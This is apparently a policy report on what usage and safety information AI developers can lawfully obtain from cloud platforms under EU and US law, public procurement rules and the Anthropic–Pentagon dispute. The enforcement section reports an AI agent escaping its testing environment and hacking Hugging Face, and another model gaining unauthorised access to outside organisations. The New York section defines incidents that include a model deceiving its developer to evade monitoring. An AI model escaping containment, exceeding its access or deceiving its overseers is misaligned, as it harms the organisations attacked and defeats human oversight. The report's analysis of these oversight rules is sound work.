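Whatever a developer sends to the AI Office is subject to confidentiality rules. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Authorities would find it hard to justify requesting every prompt from a thousand banks to calculate one percentage, and much easier to justify requesting the percentage itself.

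The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A report to the Commission about a customer could therefore reach another government, which the customer might not expect.

If the Commission opens a case that could end in a fine, the accused company may see the evidence. Its own staff receive documents with business secrets removed, while named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full versions. So if the bank gave the Commission records for a case against Anthropic, Anthropic's outside lawyers might read them in full, but its engineers could not. The Commission may ask the bank to mark and justify its secrets by a deadline, and may treat the records as not confidential if the bank does not do so.

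These rules make it safer for companies to give usage information to a regulator, but they don't make that information public. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as necessary to deal with systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. It also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

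Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered "monitoring how models are used", along with security and external evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the remark from Euronews, which reported that the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

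Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

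These cases might not settle what a developer has to know about cloud customers, since at least the OpenAI incident began in the company's own testing. But a decision about adequate monitoring could affect developers' contracts with platforms. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The platforms' billing records would be an obvious way to check usage figures.

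The EU has also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new law postpones until 2027 and 2028 the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as deciding who gets a loan. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks no changes to Articles 53 and 91, so the duties and information powers described above remain the same.

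### What data protection law permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, not companies. The number of tokens a large bank used last month is therefore not normally personal data, and any duty to keep it secret comes from contracts or trade secret law. A loan applicant's name and income are personal data, as are the login details of the employee who submits them.

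When AWS runs Claude for the bank, AWS is the data processor and must follow the bank's documented instructions unless EU law or the law of an EU country requires otherwise. A United States statute requiring usage reports would not meet that exception, so AWS could face conflicting duties if the statute covered European customers' prompts.

Giving prompts to Anthropic would need a separate legal basis. The bank could authorise Anthropic as a sub-processor, but only for the bank's own purposes. If Anthropic wanted the prompts for its own safety research, it would become a controller and need its own justification. It might cite its duties under Article 55, but that article does not specify what data to collect, so "legitimate interests" would probably be a safer basis. This requires Anthropic to show that the applicants' rights do not outweigh its need for the data. Transfers to the United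 States need a separate legal mechanism.

The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous statistics. If AWS published that 12% of requests from 2,000 European companies concerned loans, nobody could trace the figure to a loan applicant. But to produce the figure, AWS would have to run a classifier over prompts that contain applicants' names. That counts as processing personal data, even if no human reads the prompts and AWS deletes the result for each one.

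AWS could obtain permission for this in three ways:

- Each customer could instruct AWS to produce the count, perhaps through a clause in the standard contract.
- AWS could act as a controller for the statistics and find its own legal basis. The GDPR is fairly lenient about reusing data for statistical purposes if there are proper safeguards, but health data would need an additional justification.
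- An EU law could require the count.

Removing customers' names from the prompts would not be enough to make the prompts anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for a company that can identify the people it describes, but not for a recipient that can't. The ruling might help Anthropic receive short coded labels from AWS. It would help much less with full prompts, because the text of a loan application, for example, usually identifies the applicant.

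### Does the Data Act help?

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives several parties rights to data that other companies hold. None of these rights seems to entitle a developer to a platform's usage data.

The EU Data Act's best-known right lets users of connected products, such as cars and farm machines, get the data those products generate. This right does not apply to a bank sending text to Claude, because the bank is not using a connected product.

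The Act also makes it easier to leave a cloud company. Customers can take their "exportable data", which includes inputs, outputs and related metadata but excludes the cloud company's trade secrets. If this covers Bedrock, the bank could export its records from AWS and choose to give Anthropic a copy. But the right belongs to the bank, and AWS cannot export prompts it never stored.

Under a third route, public bodies, including the Commission, may request data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". Outside emergencies, they may request only non-personal data that they need for a specific public task set out in law, and they must generally have tried other ways of getting it. The Act gives official statistics as an example of such a task. A statistical office might use this route to ask AWS directly for token totals by industry, which the Commission apparently cannot do under Article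 91 of the AI Act. AWS probably would not have to classify prompts to create a new statistic, and an exceptional request is a poor basis for monthly reporting.

The Commission has proposed limiting this power to public emergencies. The proposal is part of a package of amendments to the Data Act and the GDPR, which Parliament and the member states were still negotiating when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

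### One incident at a bank

Suppose the bank builds its own software to score loan applicants, using a Claude Opus model on Bedrock, where AWS stores none of the content. For three months the software gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names, and the bank unlawfully refuses several hundred of them. An internal audit finds the pattern on 1 March 2028, after the postponed rules on credit scoring have taken effect.

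Article 73 of the Act covers incidents involving high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) confirmed in draft guidance. Unlawful discrimination can be a serious incident because it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. The bank counts as the provider of the high-risk scoring system, and Anthropic counts as the provider of the model inside it.

| Party | How it could find out | Whom it must tell | Where the chain can break |
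|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Audit or complaints | The national market surveillance authority, within 15 days | It may blame its own data and not see a reportable AI incident |
| AWS | Only if the bank tells it | Apparently nobody, under the AI Act | Its classifiers look for misuse, and a loan application looks ordinary |
| National authority | The bank's report | Bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission | The report may not identify the model |
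| Anthropic | The bank, the press or a regulator | The AI Office, within 15 days of learning of Claude's involvement | The Act does not require the bank or AWS to tell it |

Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a copy of the Act's incident rules as they stood before the 2026 amendments, gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures. The AI Office might therefore hear about the case before Anthropic does. It could then question Anthropic about an incident the company knew nothing about, which would at least start Anthropic's reporting period. If Anthropic first heard from the bank on 20 March, its report would be due by 4 April.

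If the bank had bought the software from a supplier, it would have to tell the supplier as well, but the supplier would have no duty to inform Anthropic. Under the amended rules, some reports go straight to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. These reports concern high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises, generally those whose maker also developed the model, so this rule would not cover the bank's software.

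If the same audit had taken place in December 2026, the bank's duty under Article 73 would in effect not yet have applied. Only Anthropic would have had a reporting duty under the AI Act, although it was the party least likely to know about the discrimination. The bank could have reported it voluntarily through the AI Office's new channel. The bank's financial supervisor might have learned of it under other laws, but would not have had to tell Anthropic.

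Once Anthropic knows about the bias, it has to find out whether Claude caused it. AWS has no prompts to give it. If the bank followed Anthropic's advice and kept only 30 days of logs, the logs for about two of the three months are gone, and the rest are full of applicants' personal data. The bank could instead write pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the names, run them through the same model version, and send Anthropic the results. If Claude scored the two applications in a pair differently, Anthropic would have evidence it could use without seeing any real applicant's data. If the scores matched, the fault might be in the bank's own software, or the invented applications might have left out whatever triggered the bias.

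## United States law: incident reports, stored communications and threat sharing

The two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not have required anyone to report the bank's biased loan software if it had been in New York instead of Europe. Both laws deal with much larger disasters, and neither expressly requires a developer to find out how customers use its model on another company's cloud.

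American law also does little to stop a platform from telling a developer about the platform's customers. The federal Stored Communications Act protects prompts and outputs, but a platform may give usage records to almost anyone outside government. Contracts are the main limit on sharing those records with a developer.

### What the two states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, partly to bring it closer to SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

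Under the amended New York text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report covering the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Anthropic could write this report without knowing anything about Bedrock traffic, because "intended uses" are the uses a developer expects before customers start using the model.

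Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
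| Risks from the developer's own internal use | A summary every three months | A summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
| Figures on actual use | None | None |

California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2028, New York's office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of incidents rather than uses.

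### Incidents on somebody else's cloud

The RAISE Act covers models sold through platforms. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and selling Claude through Bedrock fits that definition. The act applies to models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a single New York customer on Bedrock might be enough for it to apply.

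Very few events would count as incidents, however. New York lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

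A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

Suppose a thief with the bank's access key directs Claude step by step through an attack that does $2 billion of damage. The attack probably isn't a reportable incident, because a person was in charge throughout. It probably would be if the thief had given an AI agent a target and left it to work alone. Most of the misuse that Anthropic's and OpenAI's new monitoring systems are meant to detect would fall well short of either case.

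The rule on deception covers a model that subverts the monitoring "of its frontier developer", but on Bedrock AWS does the monitoring. Read literally, the rule might not apply to a model that fooled only AWS's classifiers.

As in Europe, the deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that receives fewer safety signals from AWS will have fewer reports to make. But large developers are also under some pressure to obtain these signals, because they must publish a safety framework that describes in detail how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework and up to $3 million for each later one. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that it relied on alerts from AWS, it would have to arrange to receive them. If it claimed to monitor all use of Claude when it couldn't, it might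 break the ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. So a developer that can't monitor some usage would most naturally have to disclose that in its framework.

AWS has no duties under either law merely for hosting Claude, though Amazon would have them for any of its own models that passed the threshold. AWS or the bank could report an incident voluntarily, because both states accept reports from the public.

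New York's office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Requiring monthly usage totals from developers might qualify. The office would find it harder to use this power to demand totals from AWS as a host, because the act's other duties and its penalties are aimed at developers.

### Could Congress override the states?

Two federal drafts in 2026 would have displaced at least some state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a later Senate draft would also override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the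 federal government block unsafe models.

Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. If one does, whether the state reporting duties survive will depend on its wording. Little information about cloud customers would be lost if they ended, because the state laws require so little of it.

### Do hosted models fall under the Stored Communications Act?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store other people's communications may disclose them. It covers two kinds of service offered to the public: an "electronic communication service", which carries messages, and a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for customers.

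Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies fit at least one of these definitions and that prompts and responses are the "contents" of communications. Pfefferkorn notes that courts have treated traffic between a web browser and a server as electronic communications for over 20 years, although there is no person at the other end, and offers this as an answer to the objection that a person typing to Claude isn't communicating with anybody. Courts have also counted search queries as contents, and a prompt is not very different from one.

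The federal government may agree. In an application for a warrant to OpenAI, an investigator cited the Stored Communications Act's rules on both contents and records. But Pfefferkorn concedes that the investigator may have copied the wording from a standard form. Courts have not yet had a chance to apply the act's definitions to AI companies.

The rule for remote computing services may fit Bedrock more easily than a chatbot. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, counts both AI prompts and the data that a business uploads to a cloud as content. The rule protects content that a company handles solely to provide storage or processing, as long as the company has no authority to access the content for other services. AWS accepts a similar restriction in its Customer Agreement. Oddly, a platform that reserved broader rights to use its customers' prompts might have a better argument that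 the rule did not apply to it.

How long AWS stores a prompt may also matter, because the rule for communication services protects content only while it is "in electronic storage". If AWS discards a prompt immediately, that rule may protect little. The remote computing rule also covers content that a service merely carries.

### Content and records

If the act does apply, it restricts disclosure of content much more than disclosure of usage records. A provider may not knowingly disclose content to any person or entity unless an exception applies. The corresponding ban for customer records covers only disclosure to government, and the act expressly permits a provider to give records to "any person other than a governmental entity", according to the text reproduced by FindLaw.

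Anthropic is not a governmental entity. AWS could therefore give it the bank's name, region and daily token count without breaking this act, even if the bank objected. If AWS had promised the bank in a contract to keep those records confidential, the bank could sue for breach of that promise. AWS's published terms contain no such promise. (Other laws could still matter where a record itself contained something sensitive, such as a patient's name in a project label.)

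The act permits this sharing but does not require it. A developer gets no right to the records.

| What AWS might disclose about the bank | To Anthropic | To a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Only under an exception, such as the bank's consent | Only under an exception, such as a warrant or an emergency |
| Usage records | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as consent, legal process or an emergency |
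| A safety signal about the bank | Unclear; may count as content | Only under an exception, whether it counts as content or a record |
| Totals across many customers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Consent is the exception in the Stored Communications Act that matters most to developers. When Bedrock customers turned on `provider_data_share` to use Claude Fable 5, they gave AWS permission that would probably have satisfied the act as well as the contract. Without it, AWS would have needed another legal basis for sending prompts to Anthropic. A provider may disclose content when doing so is necessarily incident to running the service or protecting its own rights or property, but sharing prompts so that Anthropic can study jailbreaks is hard to justify on either ground.

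The safety signal is the hardest case. Under the definition Pfefferkorn quotes, contents include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. An alert that the bank's account sent a request about building malware arguably reveals the substance of that request, even though it quotes nothing. AWS's contract, which permits it to share information that "does not include Your Content", might then allow an alert that the statute restricts. AWS could avoid the problem by getting customers' consent to such alerts in its terms. A label showing only that a request came from Claude Code is less troublesome, since it identifies the software and not what the user asked.

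A percentage calculated across thousands of customers does not reveal the contents of any communication or pertain to a particular customer, so AWS could probably share it with anyone.

The ban on giving records to government complicates voluntary incident reports. AWS would need the bank's consent, an emergency or some other exception to send New York a report naming the bank. A state law requiring platforms to file records on each customer might also conflict with the federal act, unless the state used a legal procedure the act recognises. A state that asked only for totals would probably avoid this problem.

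The act also limits the use of subpoenas in lawsuits to get stored communications from third parties, according to *Discovering Communications Between Parties and Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), an article for Colorado lawyers. If a rejected loan applicant sued Anthropic and AWS had kept the prompts, Anthropic would probably have to seek them from the bank instead of AWS.

### Sharing information about attacks

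The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to voluntarily share information about cybersecurity threats with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so for information it covers, it should override the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing content.

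The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attacker uses or a method of exploiting a software flaw, and "defensive measures" against them. It protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and limits how regulators can use the information those companies share.

This could help with an attack across several customers and clouds. If AWS saw a thief using stolen keys from ten companies, it could send Anthropic and Google the thief's IP address and a description of the technique. Google could then search its traffic for the same address. The antitrust protection is useful because all three companies sell competing AI models.

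The statute would be much less useful for other kinds of misuse. A request for help with a biological weapon is not normally a threat to a computer system. A jailbreak is a borderline case because it defeats a safeguard, but the safeguard may protect people from dangerous advice rather than a computer from intrusion. The share of customers using Claude for loan applications is not a threat indicator.

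The act probably does not override a private promise of confidentiality. A contract is not obviously a "provision of law", and another clause preserves contracts and terms of service between private parties. But the act also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that complies with it. AWS's promise to the bank would therefore remain in force, but the bank might have trouble suing if AWS broke it by sharing a genuine threat indicator. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the two clauses. A platform could avoid the question by putting permission for threat sharing in its customer terms, or by removing everything that identifies the customer from what it shares.

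The act's future is also uncertain. It expired on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it through 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). A spending law then extended it to 30 September 2026, and a later stopgap extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A House bill introduced on 8 December, three days before the act was due to expire, would extend it again as part of a measure to fund the government through 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

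Banks and utilities want the cyber information-sharing law extended through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Companies may still share threat information if the act lapses, but they lose its protections. A lapse would change little for usage records under the Stored Communications Act, which already allows AWS to give them to Anthropic. It would matter more for a threat indicator that contained part of a prompt, because the ban on disclosing content would apply again.

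### What the cloud companies learn about developers

So far this report has discussed information that AI developers lack. FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, mostly covers information passing from developers to cloud providers. The FTC, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic in January 2024 to provide documents about their partnerships, and it collected answers until September.

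The staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to developers' confidential financial and performance data. At least one cloud company could see how many customers used its partner's own API. One viewed weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to provide such information. Some partners could place engineers inside each other's companies, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge.

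At least one cloud company also had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The staff do not say whose requests produced those outputs, so this is not evidence that the company trained on its customers' traffic.

By running the platform, a cloud company can also see which industries are adopting AI and which models customers choose, including models from developers with which it has no partnership. According to documents the staff reviewed, at least one cloud company compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and used the results in business decisions.

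All three cloud companies also sell their own models, which raises a competition concern. If AWS noticed that banks were moving from a large Claude model to a smaller, faster one, it could build a cheap Nova model for the same customers, while a rival developer might not learn of the change for months. A cloud company could gain this advantage from usage records alone, without reading any prompts. The FTC staff left open whether cloud companies were using platform data to choose which models to develop. They did not find that anyone had broken the law, and their evidence is now more than two years old.

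This weakens one argument for keeping all usage information on the platform. AWS's promise not to share content protects the bank from Anthropic, but it doesn't stop Amazon from learning how Anthropic's product is selling through its own billing records. AWS's promise not to use account-level data to compete with customers does not mention developers.

Giving developers more data could create a competition problem. If AWS sent every developer a monthly breakdown for every model, with prices and customers, rivals could use it to coordinate. It would be safer to give each developer the totals for its own models and publish only broad figures for the whole market. The antitrust protection in the 2015 act covers only threat information, so it would not help.

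The FTC study also shows that a US agency can get information directly from both sides of a platform. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the commission can require companies to file "annual or special" reports and answer written questions about their business and their relations with other companies. Unlike the European Commission's power under Article 91, this power covers platforms, and the FTC has already used it to question Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud companies.

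The FTC could presumably ask them for usage totals too. It withheld or combined confidential details in the published study to protect trade secrets, and it could treat figures on customer usage the same way. But the 2024 orders covered five companies and led to a single report a year later. To get regular usage figures, the commission would have to keep issuing orders or impose an annual reporting requirement.

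## Public procurement: what government buyers forbid, permit and could require

Governments buy AI models from the same cloud companies as banks do, but they write more of the contract themselves. An agency could therefore agree to release statistics about its own use, though requiring a vendor to report on its other customers is much harder.

The best public evidence of how little a developer may know about a government customer comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

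### What Anthropic could see of military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the department. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

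The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies on sworn statements that the government did not rebut. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". After delivering the model, Anthropic could not view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov's monitoring tool gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

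If an official had used Claude to search through Americans' location records, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a contractor, an insider or the press. Anthropic did hear about some problems, such as in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Customers report refusals to get them fixed, a reason that doesn't apply to a forbidden use that works well.

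An Anthropic executive made a remark to a defence software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, Claude's abilities or something else. The department cited the episode as one of its reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

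### The government's case

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused a final demand, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk".

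The department's main argument was about who decides how the military uses its tools. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department beyond what the law requires and had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

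Michael also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Thayer (2026), an outside supporter of the department, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of critical technology. This worry is reasonable even when the control exists only in the contract, because a commander may have to stop and ask whether an order would breach it.

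The department used two different statutes, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed.

- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and relied mainly on a lack of trust.
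- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic had used its lack of visibility as a defence, telling the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation, but a weaker one to the majority's concern that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A developer can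 manipulate a model's design before delivery without seeing a prompt, though the Pentagon might catch it in testing.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

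More usage data would not have settled this dispute easily. Anthropic needed to know whether one customer was keeping two promises, and totals across many customers cannot show that. Risk scores from Claude Gov might have helped, but giving them to Anthropic would have made the company look more like the supervisor the department refused to accept.

### The OMB memoranda

Civilian agencies get their general instructions on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which issued two memoranda in April 2025.

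M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, requires agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from using non-public prompts and outputs to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. It does not require vendors to send usage statistics to anyone, but an agency could agree to this in a contract. The agency would have to do so openly, because under the memorandum agencies "must communicate clear and specific requirements" to vendors (quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

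OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies' use of AI. Most civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. Such a list can show that a benefits agency summarises claims with a language model, but not how often. An earlier OMB memorandum, from 2024, also told agencies to release aggregate figures on uses they could not list individually, so the federal government has accepted at least once that totals can be public when the details cannot.

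### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can use. In March 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, it published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would have given agencies a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much the same wording that Anthropic had refused.

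GSA postponed the clause after it drew attention from contractors, and published a longer version in June. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA requested comments on this version by 3 August to inform later action. The June draft drops the broad licence and covers only large language models.

Both drafts give the government ownership of "Government Data", which includes "anonymized data, derivative data, metadata, logs" as well as prompts and answers. The main exception is technical data, such as token counts, that contains no government information or "government usage context".

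Suppose a federal benefits agency uses 40 billion tokens in a month, a third of them to summarise claims. A platform could probably include the 40 billion in a total for all its customers. If it named the agency beside the number, that added context would remove the exception. The one-third figure comes from the agency's prompts, so it looks like derivative data, which the government would own even if the platform removed every name.

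The boundary is unclear. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) objects that "government usage context" could "broadly apply to almost any metrics". BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants GSA to exempt aggregated operational data and to let vendors use usage data to improve their products. The second request goes well beyond publishing statistics.

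Under the March draft, a vendor could use government data only to perform the contract, to provide support, or for other uses "expressly authorized in writing by the Contracting Officer". The same limits applied to a developer that supplied the model without being a party to the contract. The vendor could not mix the data with other customers' data or use it to inform its strategy or other business decisions.

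According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the June draft adds a ban on transferring government data to "any party not authorized under the contract". A vendor also may not transfer data to a company that has not accepted the relevant duties, which are set out separately for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would be the developer and AWS presumably the operator, so AWS could send Anthropic information if the contract authorised it and Anthropic accepted the developer's duties.

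The June draft also tightens the rules on human review. The March draft let people look at government data when strictly necessary, but the June draft requires controls that prevent human review "during normal operations". The Coalition, a vendors' association, objects that contractors cannot stop commercial AI providers from reviewing content. AWS's standard terms for Claude Fable allow such review, so an agency might be able to use Fable on Bedrock only if the monitoring is fully automated.

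Both drafts require notice to the agency within 72 hours of discovering an incident, followed by daily updates. The June draft sets the same deadline for reporting "any known non-adherence to this clause". These notices go to the government, and neither draft requires a platform to tell the developer as well. "Incident" is defined as in federal information security law, so a stolen password would count, but a model giving bad advice to thousands of claimants might not.

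Neither GSA draft requires usage statistics. The March draft did require vendors to provide tools that let agencies keep "detailed records of all processing activities", which an agency could have used to count its own usage. It also let the parties to an order agree to change its paragraph on data rights, so an agency could have permitted the sharing of statistics without waiting for GSA to rewrite the clause.

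### Federal cloud security terms

The federal government assesses the security of cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP. Claude received authorisation in June 2025 for the most sensitive unclassified work.

FedRAMP requires cloud companies to report regularly on security weaknesses in their systems and their progress in fixing them. FedRAMP's standing incident procedure has given companies one hour to report a suspected or confirmed incident, and under both GSA drafts, FedRAMP's procedures prevail if they conflict with the draft's terms. BSA points out that vendors must also keep usage data in internal logs to comply with FedRAMP. The records needed to count requests may therefore already exist, although nobody has to publish the count.

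Sending prompts to a developer outside the authorised system would seriously change the system the government assessed. A total that contains no federal information should raise fewer problems, but an agency would be wise to ask its security officials first.

| Terms | Disclosure to developers and subcontractors | Incident notice | Effect on usage statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda | No training of commercial models on non-public data without consent; otherwise mostly left to the contract | No fixed deadline for vendors | Allow them; require only lists of agencies' own uses |
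| GSA draft, March 2026 | For the contract, support, or uses "expressly authorized in writing" | 72 hours | Allows bare token totals; blocks breakdowns by task without consent |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Only to authorised parties that accept the relevant duties | 72 hours, also for breaches of the clause | Much the same as the March draft |
| FedRAMP | Depends on the system the government has authorised | One hour under the standing procedure | Requires security reports, not usage reports |

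### European clauses and American sales reports

The European Commission has supported model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A 2025 update has one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers attach them to a main contract.

The European clauses, like GSA's drafts, protect the buyer's data. A supplier may use a public body's datasets only to perform the contract unless the two agree otherwise. The European clauses contain more on accountability, including provisions on logging, audits and explaining how a system reached a result. They also provide for the buyer to publish information about the system in a public register. A city could use the logs to count how often its staff relied on a system and publish the count. The clauses don't require the supplier to report on its other customers.

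GSA itself is the better example of a government body that makes vendors report numbers regularly. Under its Transactional Data Reporting rules, participating vendors report each month what agencies have bought through GSA's main catalogue of contracts, including quantities and prices. GSA wanted this information to negotiate better prices, but if an agency pays by the token, an accurate sales report also shows how many tokens it used. The report would show less about usage if the agency paid a flat subscription fee, or if a reseller listed the whole purchase as "cloud services".

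These reports cover only sales to government, but GSA has also asked vendors about their sales to private customers. Under its older pricing rules, a vendor seeking a place in the catalogue had to disclose the discounts it gave commercial buyers so that GSA could ask for a similar price.

### Can a government make a vendor report on everyone else?

The pricing rules show that a government can require vendors to disclose information about their other customers as a condition of doing business with it. A vendor that doesn't want to disclose this information can sell elsewhere. There are several reasons to doubt that the same approach would work for AI usage data.

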